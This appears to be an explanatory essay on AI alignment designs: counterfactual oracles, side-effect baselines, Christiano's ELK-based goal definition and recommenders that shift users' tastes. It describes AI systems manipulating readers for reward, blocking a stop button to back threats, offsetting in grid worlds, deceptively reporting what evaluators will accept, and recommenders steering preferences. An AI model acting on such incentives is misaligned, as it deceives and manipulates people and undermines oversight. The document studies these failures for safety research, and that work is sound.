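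An AI that can't find out what people would have said still has to act, and it could do so by maximising the average reward over the possible answers. In the grid example, suppose the counterfactual agent can never learn whether the mother would have said "banker" or "doctor", and regards them as equally likely. Going for the money has an expected score of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, and going for the stethoscope has ½ × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The agent goes for the money, as if she had said "banker", because that reward function uses bigger numbers. The designers could rescale the two reward functions so that the best result under each is worth the same, but then what the agent does would depend on the scale they chose, not on the mother's opinion.

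## Forking anew at each question: counterfactual oracles and step-by-step baselines

A counterfactual world that separates from the actual one in 2030 will have had ten years to drift from it by 2040. The designers could instead make a new fork whenever they need a verdict. The two worlds would then share their whole history, including digital minds, until the AI answers a question. They would differ only in that nobody in the counterfactual world reads the answer.

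### An answer that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still affect events, because people act on its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough traders believe the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle gets the top score for accuracy.

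Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which can't earn anything in this way. It works in a fixed order:

1. Somebody asks a question and the oracle writes its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The designers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
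4. Occasionally the answer is erased. Nobody reads it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

One suitable reward is:

reward = I × −(F − o)²

F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when o is the average value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers cannot increase the reward, because it is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

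Suppose that in June 2040 the legislature wants to know what a panel of citizens would conclude, after a month's study, about pausing digital minds overnight. The oracle predicts what the panel would say if nobody saw the prediction. The panel's members have lived among digital minds for years, so they need no report, and their world has at most a month to diverge from the actual one. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions submitted for such oracles similarly asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

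After an erasure the panel must actually meet, or there would be no outcome to score. Erasing more often costs more but doesn't affect drift. Each erasure makes the counterfactual world actual for a month, so the oracle can compare its estimates with what people in that world said. An AI reconstructing the 2030s without itself can never make this comparison.

Christiano describes a related problem in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where he notes that old training data "becomes less relevant" as a problem changes. He proposes having people label a random sample of live cases, chosen only after the AI has dealt with them. If the AI can't predict which cases people will check, it can't behave well only on those. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates erasure with this kind of sampling. It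 adds that the oracle may still perform very badly while adjusting to a change.

### When the unread world is the wrong one

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their oracle on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on its forecasts. If people read a forecast, the company made 70% of the profit it would have made had nobody read it, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained on the cases where the forecast was erased learned to predict them almost perfectly, but its forecasts stayed wrong whenever people read them. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been right after people read it, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

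Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer knows its premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Asking instead for an answer that stays true after people read it creates another problem, because more than one answer may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors read the answer too. An answer of 10% would become correct once they read it, but so would 80% or 90%, so the oracle's choice among them determines the startup's chance of success.

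Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, chosen by a rule that the designers fix in advance. Under fairly mild conditions, the range runs from the result if the oracle gave no answer to the value people would reach by asking repeatedly, taking the last answer into account each time. For the company above, the successive values are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses asking instead for a separate prediction for each action people might take in response. For example, a prediction of profits "if investors put in another million" already accounts for the investors' reaction.

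This objection has less force against verdicts than against forecasts. If the legislature wants to know what a panel would conclude without the AI's advice, the world in which nobody reads the oracle's answer is the right one to ask about. But a forecast that is correct for that world may be wrong for the actual one. Suppose legislators ask how many digital minds will be running next year, and the oracle correctly answers 100 million for the world in which its answer goes unread. If they read that number and start drafting a law to protect digital minds, owners may delete half of them before the law takes effect.

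Other AI systems create problems for both kinds of question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that people who find that an oracle's answer has been erased must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on the forum post extends this to oracles with different owners. Each owner erases some answers, but the other oracles' answers remain visible, so the oracles could learn from one another's influence and still make manipulative predictions.

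*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that the counterfactual world probably has to contain no powerful AI. It adds that people would be unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model asked to imagine them doing so may infer that something strange is happening. But the actual world of 2040 is full of AI systems, and removing them all would bring back the drift that a new fork was supposed to avoid. Keeping the panel away from AI assistants for a month would be a smaller change, although its members would already have had ten years of conversations with those assistants.

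### Erasure inside the AI's model

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that never has to erase an answer in the actual world. It learns from the actual world but chooses its answers with a second model, called the planning world. This model starts from the present state of the world, except that people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best predict events there and shows that answer to people in the actual world.

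The users always get their answer, but the oracle never observes anyone looking at a blank screen. Holtman suggests either erasing some answers at random after all, or using cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would. For example, a panel that had just read a forecast about pensions could show how people judge digital minds without advice, but only if the forecast didn't affect how much they trusted AI.

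Leaving something out of the planning world removes only the AI's direct reason to interfere with it. Holtman applies the same method to a stop button, which has no effect in the planning world, so the AI gains nothing directly by keeping people from pressing it. But the people in that world still believe the button works, so an AI that found it useful to threaten them might block the button first to make its threats more convincing.

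### Three baselines for side effects

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid needless damage face the same choice of when to fork. They can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so they penalise it for making the world different from some baseline:

total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the current state and the baseline)

The number β sets how much the difference matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

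- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began. This corresponds to a snapshot.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. This corresponds to one old fork that runs on.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. This corresponds to a new fork for each question.

They also compared ways of measuring the difference. Their own measure, relative reachability, calculates how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. The penalty is the average of these losses.

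They trained simple agents in small grid worlds, each designed to expose a particular fault. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the original state can't be restored once someone eats the sushi. Neither inaction baseline led the agent to interfere, since the person would have eaten the sushi without the agent too.

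In the vase world, a belt will carry a vase to its end and break it, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The inaction baseline is the world where the agent never acted. The vase is broken in that world, so an intact vase counts as a difference, and many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase alone after rescuing it, because one step later the rescue was already part of the baseline.

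Two more tests looked at a box that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner, and at an off switch that it could disable. The results for relative reachability were:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Safe | Puts the vase back in most versions | Safe |
| Box | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Off switch | Safe | Disables it if the penalty counts only losses | Not tested |

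The box example mainly tested the measure of difference. A cruder measure, which checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed in this example with all three baselines. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible push, so the penalty for pushing the box into the corner was no higher than for pushing it somewhere harmless.

The stepwise baseline did best overall, but it can hide delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare what happens. This catches the broken vase if the simulation runs long enough. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a window of fixed length misses any damage that comes after it.

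Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment always leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no more damage than a crash, so the penalty ignores it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that inaction is not always a safe policy under either inaction baseline.

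A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), found a fault in what had seemed the stepwise baseline's main advantage, because some offsetting is desirable. If an agent opens a door on its way to a shop, and leaving it open would cause damage, the agent should close it again. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. The paper suggests going back to the older inaction baseline and using the task reward to mark which effects people want to keep. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalise one action several times or penalise doing nothing.

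### What each new fork inherits

A verdict from a new fork has the same problem as the open door. The panel of June 2040 hasn't read the oracle's latest answer, but its members have read or heard about all the earlier ones. If those answers changed how they think about digital minds, the new fork starts with that change already made. The verdict is therefore uninfluenceable within each episode, but the oracle's answers in one episode can influence the verdicts in later ones.

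Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the motive for such changes by rewarding the oracle only for its current episode. They show why this matters using another design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. If its reward covered several questions, it could give individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. For instance, two five-bit answers make a ten-bit message that nobody has checked.

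It is less certain that training produces an AI that ignores later episodes. A commenter on the forum post describes a training method that scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. A model that goes unscrambled for long enough will tend to be one whose answers also make later questions easier, even though each success or failure is judged on one episode alone. Other participants replied that the usual training methods have no obvious mechanism like this, but one thought that models which plan beyond the episode might be easier for training to find.

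Influence can also build up without any motive. Suppose the oracle habitually describes digital minds as products. Each answer makes readers slightly less willing to protect these minds, even if nothing in the oracle's training rewards that result.

Suppose 60% of people favour protection at the start, and each answer lowers this by 0.2 percentage points. The designers investigate any answer that moves opinion by 1 point or more, so they never investigate. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because reliably detecting a 0.2-point shift would take a poll of nearly a million people in each of two groups. After 100 episodes, the answers have lowered support by 20 points, enough to take it from 60% to 40% and reverse the majority if nothing else changed. If each answer had instead pushed opinion up or down at random, the total shift would typically have been only about 0.2 × √100 = 2 points.

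One old fork avoids all of this influence, but its people also miss everything that the actual world learns about digital minds. Suppose that good evidence and first-hand experience would raise support by 0.3 points per episode if the oracle had no influence. The best-informed verdict after 100 episodes would then be 90% support. The old fork stays at 60%, because its people have never met a digital mind. A new fork gives 60 + 30 − 20 = 70%. If experience adds only 0.1 points per episode, the order reverses:

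| Effect of experience per episode | Well-informed verdict | One old fork | New fork each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 points | 90% | 60% (30 too low) | 70% (20 too low) |
| +0.1 points | 70% | 60% (10 too low) | 50% (20 too low) |

With steady rates like these, the new fork is more accurate whenever an episode teaches people more than it misleads them, however many episodes there are. But it may also matter whom the errors favour. The old fork's errors come from ignorance and could favour anyone. If an AI did plan across episodes, it would push opinion towards verdicts it could easily satisfy.

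The old fork would be of limited use as a check on the new ones. In the first row of the table, support is 10 points higher in the new fork than in the old one. The designers would probably conclude that experience had made people kinder to digital minds, and not suspect that the oracle had lowered support by 20 points.

A fork of intermediate age could do better than either. The calculation so far assumes that the old fork loses touch at a steady rate, but two worlds may stay close for a while and then diverge faster. Suppose a fork made L episodes ago misses 0.003 × L² points of what people have learned, which again comes to 30 points after 100 episodes. It also contains the influence of the 100 − L answers that came before it:

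total error = 0.2 × (100 − L) + 0.003 × L²

The error is smallest when L is about 33, at 16.7 points, compared with 20 for a new fork and 30 for the oldest one. But the designers can observe a one-episode fork whenever they erase an answer. They would have to do without the oracle for 33 episodes in a row to observe a 33-episode fork. Otherwise the AI would have to estimate what people would have said, as it did for the world that forked in 2030.

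## Christiano's 2021 proposal: deliberators who live in the actual world

In Christiano's second proposal, the deliberators live with the AI, under its protection, so there is no fork. The proposal comes from an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by his research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Most of the report is about training an AI to answer truthfully about what it knows. The appendix sketches how people could use such an AI to define its goal, with the deliberators repeatedly passing the job of judging to slightly later versions of themselves.

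The appendix presents this as a rough illustration and doesn't claim that the definition is precise or even desirable.

### Handing the judgement to tomorrow

Suppose the AI asks a woman in 2030 which of its possible actions would have the best consequences by 2040. She doesn't know, but she can say which of two possible versions of herself tomorrow she would rather trust with the question. In the appendix's example, the AI locks the door in one possible future and leaves it unlocked in another. If she has eaten in the first future and missed a meal in the second, she will probably choose the version of herself from the first.

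In the simplest form, the procedure goes like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and the futures they would lead to.
2. The woman looks at the people in those futures and picks the one she would most like to hand the decision to, called H₁. This will usually be herself a day later, but she can choose someone wiser.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, then whom that person would pick, and so on for a long time.
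4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person, H_limit, would like most.

The AI predicts the whole chain before it acts, so the deliberators live in futures that the AI could bring about. They become actual only if the AI creates the future they live in.

The appendix mentions the moral value of an alien form of life as a question that today's people may lack the concepts to answer. Digital minds raise much the same question, and the woman in 2030 doesn't have to answer it. The person who answers in 2040 has lived among digital minds and learned about them gradually, so she doesn't have to learn from a report that they exist. This removes most of the staleness and the mismatch of problems, but the AI has been present throughout her ten years of education.

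Small risks can also add up. A daily chain from 2030 to 2040 has about 3,650 links. If each link had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the decision to someone whose judgement had gone permanently wrong, the chain would fail about 31% of the time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this kind of risk because people already take it. What they do today affects who they are tomorrow, and they hope to end up wiser. The comparison is fair only if living with the AI doesn't make such errors more likely.

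### What the AI must answer truthfully

The woman can't inspect tomorrow, so she relies on the AI's predictions, such as a video of what a camera would record. A woman who looks healthy in the video might be an actress, an automaton, a moving picture in front of the lens, or the real woman with tiny computers controlling some of her neurons. The AI has to tell the woman watching whether the ordinary explanation of what she sees is true.

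The appendix calls this narrow elicitation. It covers only questions that people already understand and that anyone who knew the facts could answer clearly. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". The AI can attribute this to chance, even if tiny machines in his brain affected the choice, because people had no better explanation before. But if the machines make Bob answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the AI mustn't say that he learned it at school.

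So the AI can leave it to the woman to judge whether digital minds suffer or deserve a vote. It only has to judge whether she is alive, fed and really herself. According to the appendix, hard cases shouldn't matter, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This argument is weaker once people can copy themselves. By 2040 the woman might want to pass the decision to a digital copy of herself, and it may be unclear whether the copy is her.

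Nobody yet knows how to guarantee even these narrow answers. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurements of sunshine. One AI might report its own beliefs, while another might give whatever answers the evaluators would accept as true. As long as the evaluators are right, both get the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce the honest one, even if all the feedback is correct.

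The two AIs could give the same answers about the woman's safety throughout training in 2030. They would differ in a future where a convincing double has replaced her, because the second AI would say what the evaluators would believe after watching the video.

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the wrong AI, and it still allows for methods that examine the system's internals. ARC is now pursuing one. *Returning to ARC*, by the centre's executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect misalignment.

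### Why the deliberators should be ordinary people

After the report came out, Wei Dai asked Christiano what was wrong with the sealed deliberation of 2012. Christiano's main worry, which Wei Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. A smaller worry was that the definition depended on hypothetical people very unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He also doubted that realistic methods could get an AI to reveal mathematical facts far too complex for people to work out themselves.

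The new version relies on predictions that the AI should find easier. Some are simple predictions about people, and the rest are predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. Christiano ideally wanted the people in the chain to be indistinguishable from those who will really exist. Then none of them would notice that no AI would actually build their world and conclude that they must be hypothetical people whose job is to define the AI's goal. H in the 2012 design could hardly avoid that conclusion, because H was sitting in front of an infinitely powerful computer.

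Wei Dai doubted that the predictions would be so easy. An AI that seeks power needs to predict only likely futures, but the chain might run through very unlikely ones. Suppose each person picks a successor from a future that has a one in ten chance of following from their own. After six links, the chain reaches a future with a one in a million chance of happening. That future might be strange in ways the AI never had a reason to study.

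The appendix's adjustment for an uncertain world helps a little, because people choose among probability distributions over successors and so can't pick the future in which every chance event goes well. But they can still choose a distribution that follows from something the AI would be very unlikely to do.

Christiano replied that he wanted successors who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, partly because he shared the fear of "alien" deliberators. He also expected the AI to reason about them only very abstractly, predicting that they wouldn't want to be powerless but not what they would say in any detail. It could then keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and wait until they knew how they wanted to use that influence.

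This reply makes the forecasting problem much easier, but the AI of 2030 then learns almost nothing specific about digital minds from the chain. It is in effect instructed to keep the options open. The appendix assumes that people are content with an AI that mostly waits and does only the basics by their present moral views, but waiting is less attractive when 100 million digital minds may be suffering while people deliberate.

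### Judging only their own future

Wei Dai's second objection was about what anybody could ask H_limit, who would be thinking about their own life and problems, not about what somebody should do in 2030. The AI could copy H_limit, put the copy in a virtual room and explain the case. But the copy would then know that it wasn't living in the real world, which Christiano had hoped to avoid.

Christiano wanted to ask people only what they want for their own future, much as they might instruct their own AI. Unlike the ideal adviser in moral philosophy, they wouldn't have to be told about somebody else's circumstances. The AI would compare the possible futures. If it predicts that people in one future will want something it can't deliver, it can choose an earlier action that puts it in a better position. The people in the unsuccessful future never have to work out where the AI went wrong, or even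 know that it is considering alternatives.

Suppose the AI of 2030 considers three possible futures for the next decade. In future A, it makes people comfortable and saves nothing. By 2040 they want it to run 100 million digital minds in decent conditions, but it has enough computers for only 5 million. In future B, it has built up enough computers for all 100 million. In future C, it has persuaded people that digital minds are toys, so they want nothing done for them.

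| Future | What its people want for digital minds | Share of those wishes the AI can satisfy | Share it would satisfy by the wishes of people in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decent conditions for all | 5% | 5% |
| B | Decent conditions for all | 100% | 100% |
| C | Nothing | 100% | 0% |

If the AI judges each future by how well it satisfies the people in it, it will rightly prefer B to A. But C satisfies people as well as B does and takes much less to bring about. This is the same problem as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but with a whole population.

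*Eliciting latent knowledge* deals with C by separating the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. Someone from B could ask the AI what happens in C and reject C. Manipulating the people in C is then pointless, since nobody asks them to evaluate it. However, people are no longer judging only their own future, and the person from B has to rely on the AI's report about C. The appendix also warns that the person judging may have different preferences from everyone in the future they judge.

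### Preferring the world that made you

Christiano doubted that people could always say only what they wanted next. They might grow wiser and realise that something in their past was a mistake. If they told the AI, it might choose a different action in 2030, and their own future would never happen. So they might prefer not to mention it.

Suppose that in 2040 the woman discovers how badly the AI treated the first digital minds in 2032. If it had treated them well, she would have taken another job and never met her daughter's father. She could say that the AI should have acted differently, but if she does, the AI may never bring about the future that contains her daughter.

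Speaking up can't take anything from her if that future is already actual, because nobody can undo 2032, but it could take away everything she cares about if that future is only one of the AI's predictions. Christiano hoped that nobody in the chain could tell which was true, but someone who understands the scheme will know that she can't tell. If she cares enough about her own future, she has a reason to keep quiet and no comparable reason to speak. It would be safer for her to know nothing about how the AI uses her answers, but that is an odd requirement for the people responsible for its goal.

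Christiano distinguished two kinds of regret. People might regret something about their own early deliberation, which he thought was basically a problem for any approach. They might also regret something the AI did but be too selfish to want it undone, which he thought was more specific to his proposal.

The bias can do damage even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a woman in future A compares A with B. She can see that the AI has done far better for digital minds in B, but B doesn't contain her friends or her daughter, so she chooses A. If people in every future do the same, the AI gains nothing by building up computers in the 2030s. The designers could go back to measuring how much the AI had delivered of what people wanted, which would show A's failure. But that measure wouldn't distinguish C from B. Christiano accepted this dilemma. He thought similar problems were worse for many other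 proposals, including other schemes in which overseers rate alternatives to their own world.

People in a world that forked in 2030 have less at stake in this respect. If the AI is never going to build their world, they lose nothing by admitting that it should have acted differently.

### Protection in place of causal separation

The proposal relies on the AI to protect people from manipulation, and on judges who haven't been shaped by the action they are judging. It can't rely on causal separation, because the AI's actions affect the deliberators all the time.

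The second safeguard is easiest to see at the first link. The woman judges an action before the AI takes it, so the action can't already have changed her. But she may not notice that something will influence her judgement later. In the appendix's example, she watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point, and narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal the trick, because she doesn't understand how advertisements affect her values.

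The proposed defence compares her with other versions of herself. She could have watched many different advertisements, and she had no strong preference among them. If 999 out of 1,000 would have left her thinking that a world of paperclips would be terrible, the AI should give little weight to the one version of her who disagrees. The defence doesn't require anyone to identify the manipulation or explain how it works.

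The same method could protect her views on digital minds. Suppose the AI can show her any one of 100 documentaries, and she doesn't mind which. Any of 96 would lead her to support legal protection for digital minds, and any of the other four would lead her to oppose it. If the AI goes by the average of her verdicts across all 100, it gains nothing by picking one of the four.

Wei Dai asked why this wouldn't also block good arguments, such as one the woman hears from a friend. Christiano agreed that it would, unless she had specifically wanted that kind of influence. If only four of the 100 documentaries report a sound experiment showing that digital minds feel nothing, the average discards that discovery too. Christiano suggested that people draw up something like a list of approved influences in advance. In 2030, the woman could ask to hear about any experiment that two independent laboratories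 had repeated. But she would have to think of this request beforehand, and if her AI had also influenced both laboratories, the list would let that influence through.

The average can also be wrong when the right conditions are rare. In the appendix's example, most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. Ordinary air would then be the exception, so a simple average would favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. The suggested remedy is to give more weight to situations that resemble the ones people are adapted to. That gives little guidance about 2040, since nobody is adapted to living among digital minds.

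The appendix does not treat what would have happened by default as safe, because other sophisticated manipulators may be active in that case. This counts against asking people in a world without the AI, since they would have nobody to defend them from those manipulators. But defending people also requires counterfactuals, because to detect a rival's manipulation, the AI has to work out what the woman would have concluded if the rival had acted differently. According to the appendix, it is very unclear whether anyone can get an AI to answer such questions. The AI may also have to consider changing many decisions at once. Christiano gave the example of two AIs that both want to manipulate someone. If one failed, the other would succeed, so changing only one AI's decision would make no difference to the person's views.

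One reader of the report pointed out a weakness in the other safeguard. If the future is too strange for the judges to understand, they may fall back on asking whether the people in it seem happy, and manipulated people may seem very happy. Christiano agreed that deferring to future people would bring the problem back, and that the paperclip example makes judging futures look too easy, since a realistic bad future might be hard to tell from a flourishing one. He relied on the links being short. He wouldn't expect to judge a person several years ahead himself, but he could ask someone from the year before that person, once he had established that things were going well up to then.

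### From 2030 to 2040, one day at a time

At the first link, in 2030, the woman knows nothing about digital minds and the AI has had no time to influence her. The main danger is that the AI will describe tomorrow falsely, so the result depends on its honesty, which nobody can yet guarantee.

During the early 2030s, digital minds become cheap. She meets one at work, then another at her bank. Every evening she compares who she will be tomorrow with who she is today and finds nothing to object to. The change over ten years may be enormous, but she never has to approve it as a whole. She could ask the AI to compare her with who she was in 2030, but she would then be judging the change by the values it had given her.

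Averaging over possible futures protects her from a documentary the AI picked for its unusual effect. It protects her much less from an effect that all those futures share. If the AI would be pleasant and obedient whatever it did, all 100 versions of her may come to like owning a digital mind. Nobody chose that outcome from a range of alternatives, so it won't stand out from the average.

By the later 2030s, she is also learning from other people, each of whom may have an AI that helps them persuade her. In an earlier essay on separating deliberation from competition, Christiano doubted that anyone could fully solve this problem. Two people who want to think in peace could live apart for a while, but they would stop learning from each other, and one might come back as an opponent. He also worried about removing competition, because competition puts some pressure on communities to correct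 their mistakes. A community that never has to face its rivals could keep a foolish view of digital minds for a very long time.

In 2040 the legislature has to decide on the minds' legal standing. The woman can consult the minds, read the laboratories' results, and change her view if what she learns surprises her. An AI that follows her wishes will respond to a vote to protect the minds, whereas one that follows the verdicts of people in a forked world may ignore it. However, her wishes reflect both her attachment to the life she has and everything the AI let into it.

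A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* expresses the more modest hope that the AI will give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want. If AI takes part in that process, people should choose when and how, without being forced by competition. The woman might ask her AI in 2031 to hold back the inventions that make digital minds cheap until she has thought about them. If a competitor's AI makes the same inventions a year later, she will have had one more year to think.

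## Recommender systems: judging by the tastes users would have had

Many companies already run AI systems that change the people whose reactions they learn from. A recommender system, for example, chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, and usually learns from what the user clicks on. Suppose a man joins a video service because he likes cookery. A year later he mostly watches videos about a miracle diet, but if he had never joined, he would have taken up gardening. The service could show him cookery based on his original tastes, the diet based on his current tastes, or gardening based on the tastes he would have developed without it.

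His original tastes are the ones he had at a single moment. His current tastes belong to someone who lives with the AI, like the woman in Christiano's 2021 proposal. The gardener's tastes come from a counterfactual world that has continued for a year. Researchers have built recommenders that use each of these three sets of tastes and tested them on simulated users.

### Scoring by a model of the original user

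*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses the first option, using the example of a recommender whose designers want clicks but don't want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so changing opinions is a means of getting clicks. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive. To remove it, the paper proposes training a separate model of the user's original opinions and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward.

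Suppose the service is choosing ten videos for the man's first week. He has a 50% chance of clicking on any cookery video and a 40% chance of clicking on the first diet video. But seeing the first diet video converts him, and he then has a 90% chance of clicking on each later diet video.

| Ten videos | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by his original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 |
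| Diet | 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |

A recommender that maximises actual clicks converts him, and one that follows his original opinions shows him cookery. But if he had a 60% chance of clicking on a diet video from the start, the redesigned recommender would also choose the diet, which would score 6 against 5 for cookery, and he would still be converted. The score neither rewards nor penalises his conversion. Everitt and colleagues say that their concept of an incentive excludes such side effects.

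The design also depends on the model predicting what the original user would do. If it learns from people who have already watched a string of diet videos, its predictions will reflect the videos' effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the service offered that post on its own. Such data would be scarce, because few people use a service to look at one post. The model would also be bad at recommending a language course, since hardly anyone clicks on lesson five without having seen the first four.

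The designers might prefer to use all their data and have the model hold only the man's opinions fixed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw attention to a problem with this that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified in 2021. If a user's opinions carry information about the reward, a system can influence them systematically even when it has no incentive to. The diet videos show how this could happen. They change what the man thinks of the diet, but they also teach him its vocabulary and the names of its gurus:

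| His opinion of the diet | His knowledge of it | Click rate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | Little | 40% |
| Convinced | A lot | 90% |
| Doubtful | A lot | No data |

To hold his opinion fixed, the model has to predict the last row, which is not in its data. A model that has learned that opinions drive clicks and one that has learned that knowledge drives them both fit the data perfectly, but the first predicts 40% and the second 90%. With the second, the recommender converts him just as it would have before the redesign.

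A model of the original user also goes out of date. If the man becomes a vegetarian on his doctor's advice, the service keeps offering him roast beef. Farquhar and colleagues recommend holding a person's state fixed only where designers expect it to change relatively little.

### Estimating how tastes would have drifted

To follow the tastes the man would have developed without the service, its designers need to know how his tastes would have changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call such changes natural preference shifts. Their ideal baseline is the tastes people would develop if they could see and absorb everything on offer and had full control over what they watched. No data could show this, so the researchers instead use the tastes people would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

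Picking at random is therefore the default policy, but it also influences users' tastes. If 80% of a service's videos are about football, a random recommender shows mostly football, and the man's "natural" tastes are the ones he would have after watching mostly football for a year.

The method has four steps:

1. A neural network learns to infer users' tastes from records of what a service offered them and what they chose. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the designers have to assume how tastes lead to choices.
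2. The network simulates how users would respond to a recommender that they have never used. It predicts a choice, adds that choice to the user's record, predicts the user's next tastes, and repeats.
3. The designers run this simulation with the random recommender to estimate natural tastes, and with the new recommender to estimate the tastes it would produce.
4. They score what users choose under the new recommender by their current tastes, their initial tastes and their natural tastes. Training on the sum of the three scores penalises the recommender for moving people away from their initial or natural tastes.

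Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all the tastes started near 130 degrees. The users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the service to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in either of two parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to please, so a recommender could gain by steering users' tastes there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

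The table compares recommenders that looked only one step ahead with others that planned over the whole interaction. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores use the users' true tastes:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
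| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender satisfied current tastes best, but it did so by driving users towards a single region of the circle. What they ended up watching had negative value by their natural tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the score by current tastes by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that a slight cost, though a company might consider it large. The high sum is less impressive than it looks, because the recommender was trained on that sum. The penalized recommender also satisfied users' initial tastes better than the tastes they had at the time, which may not be what people want from a service.

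A real service would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues used the network both to train the long-term recommenders and to judge them, it correctly ranked the one with the penalty higher. But it scored the one without the penalty at +1.48 by users' natural tastes, when the true score was −1.83. Designers who trusted that estimate would have believed that the recommendations mildly suited those tastes, when in fact they went against them. This error arose after only ten steps, with users who all followed the same simple rules.

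### Letting tastes take their natural course

Farquhar and colleagues approach the problem by asking which parts of the world an AI shouldn't use as a means to its ends. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective leaves out any benefit that an action brings by changing something delicate:

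score of an action = expected reward if the AI takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have after a default action

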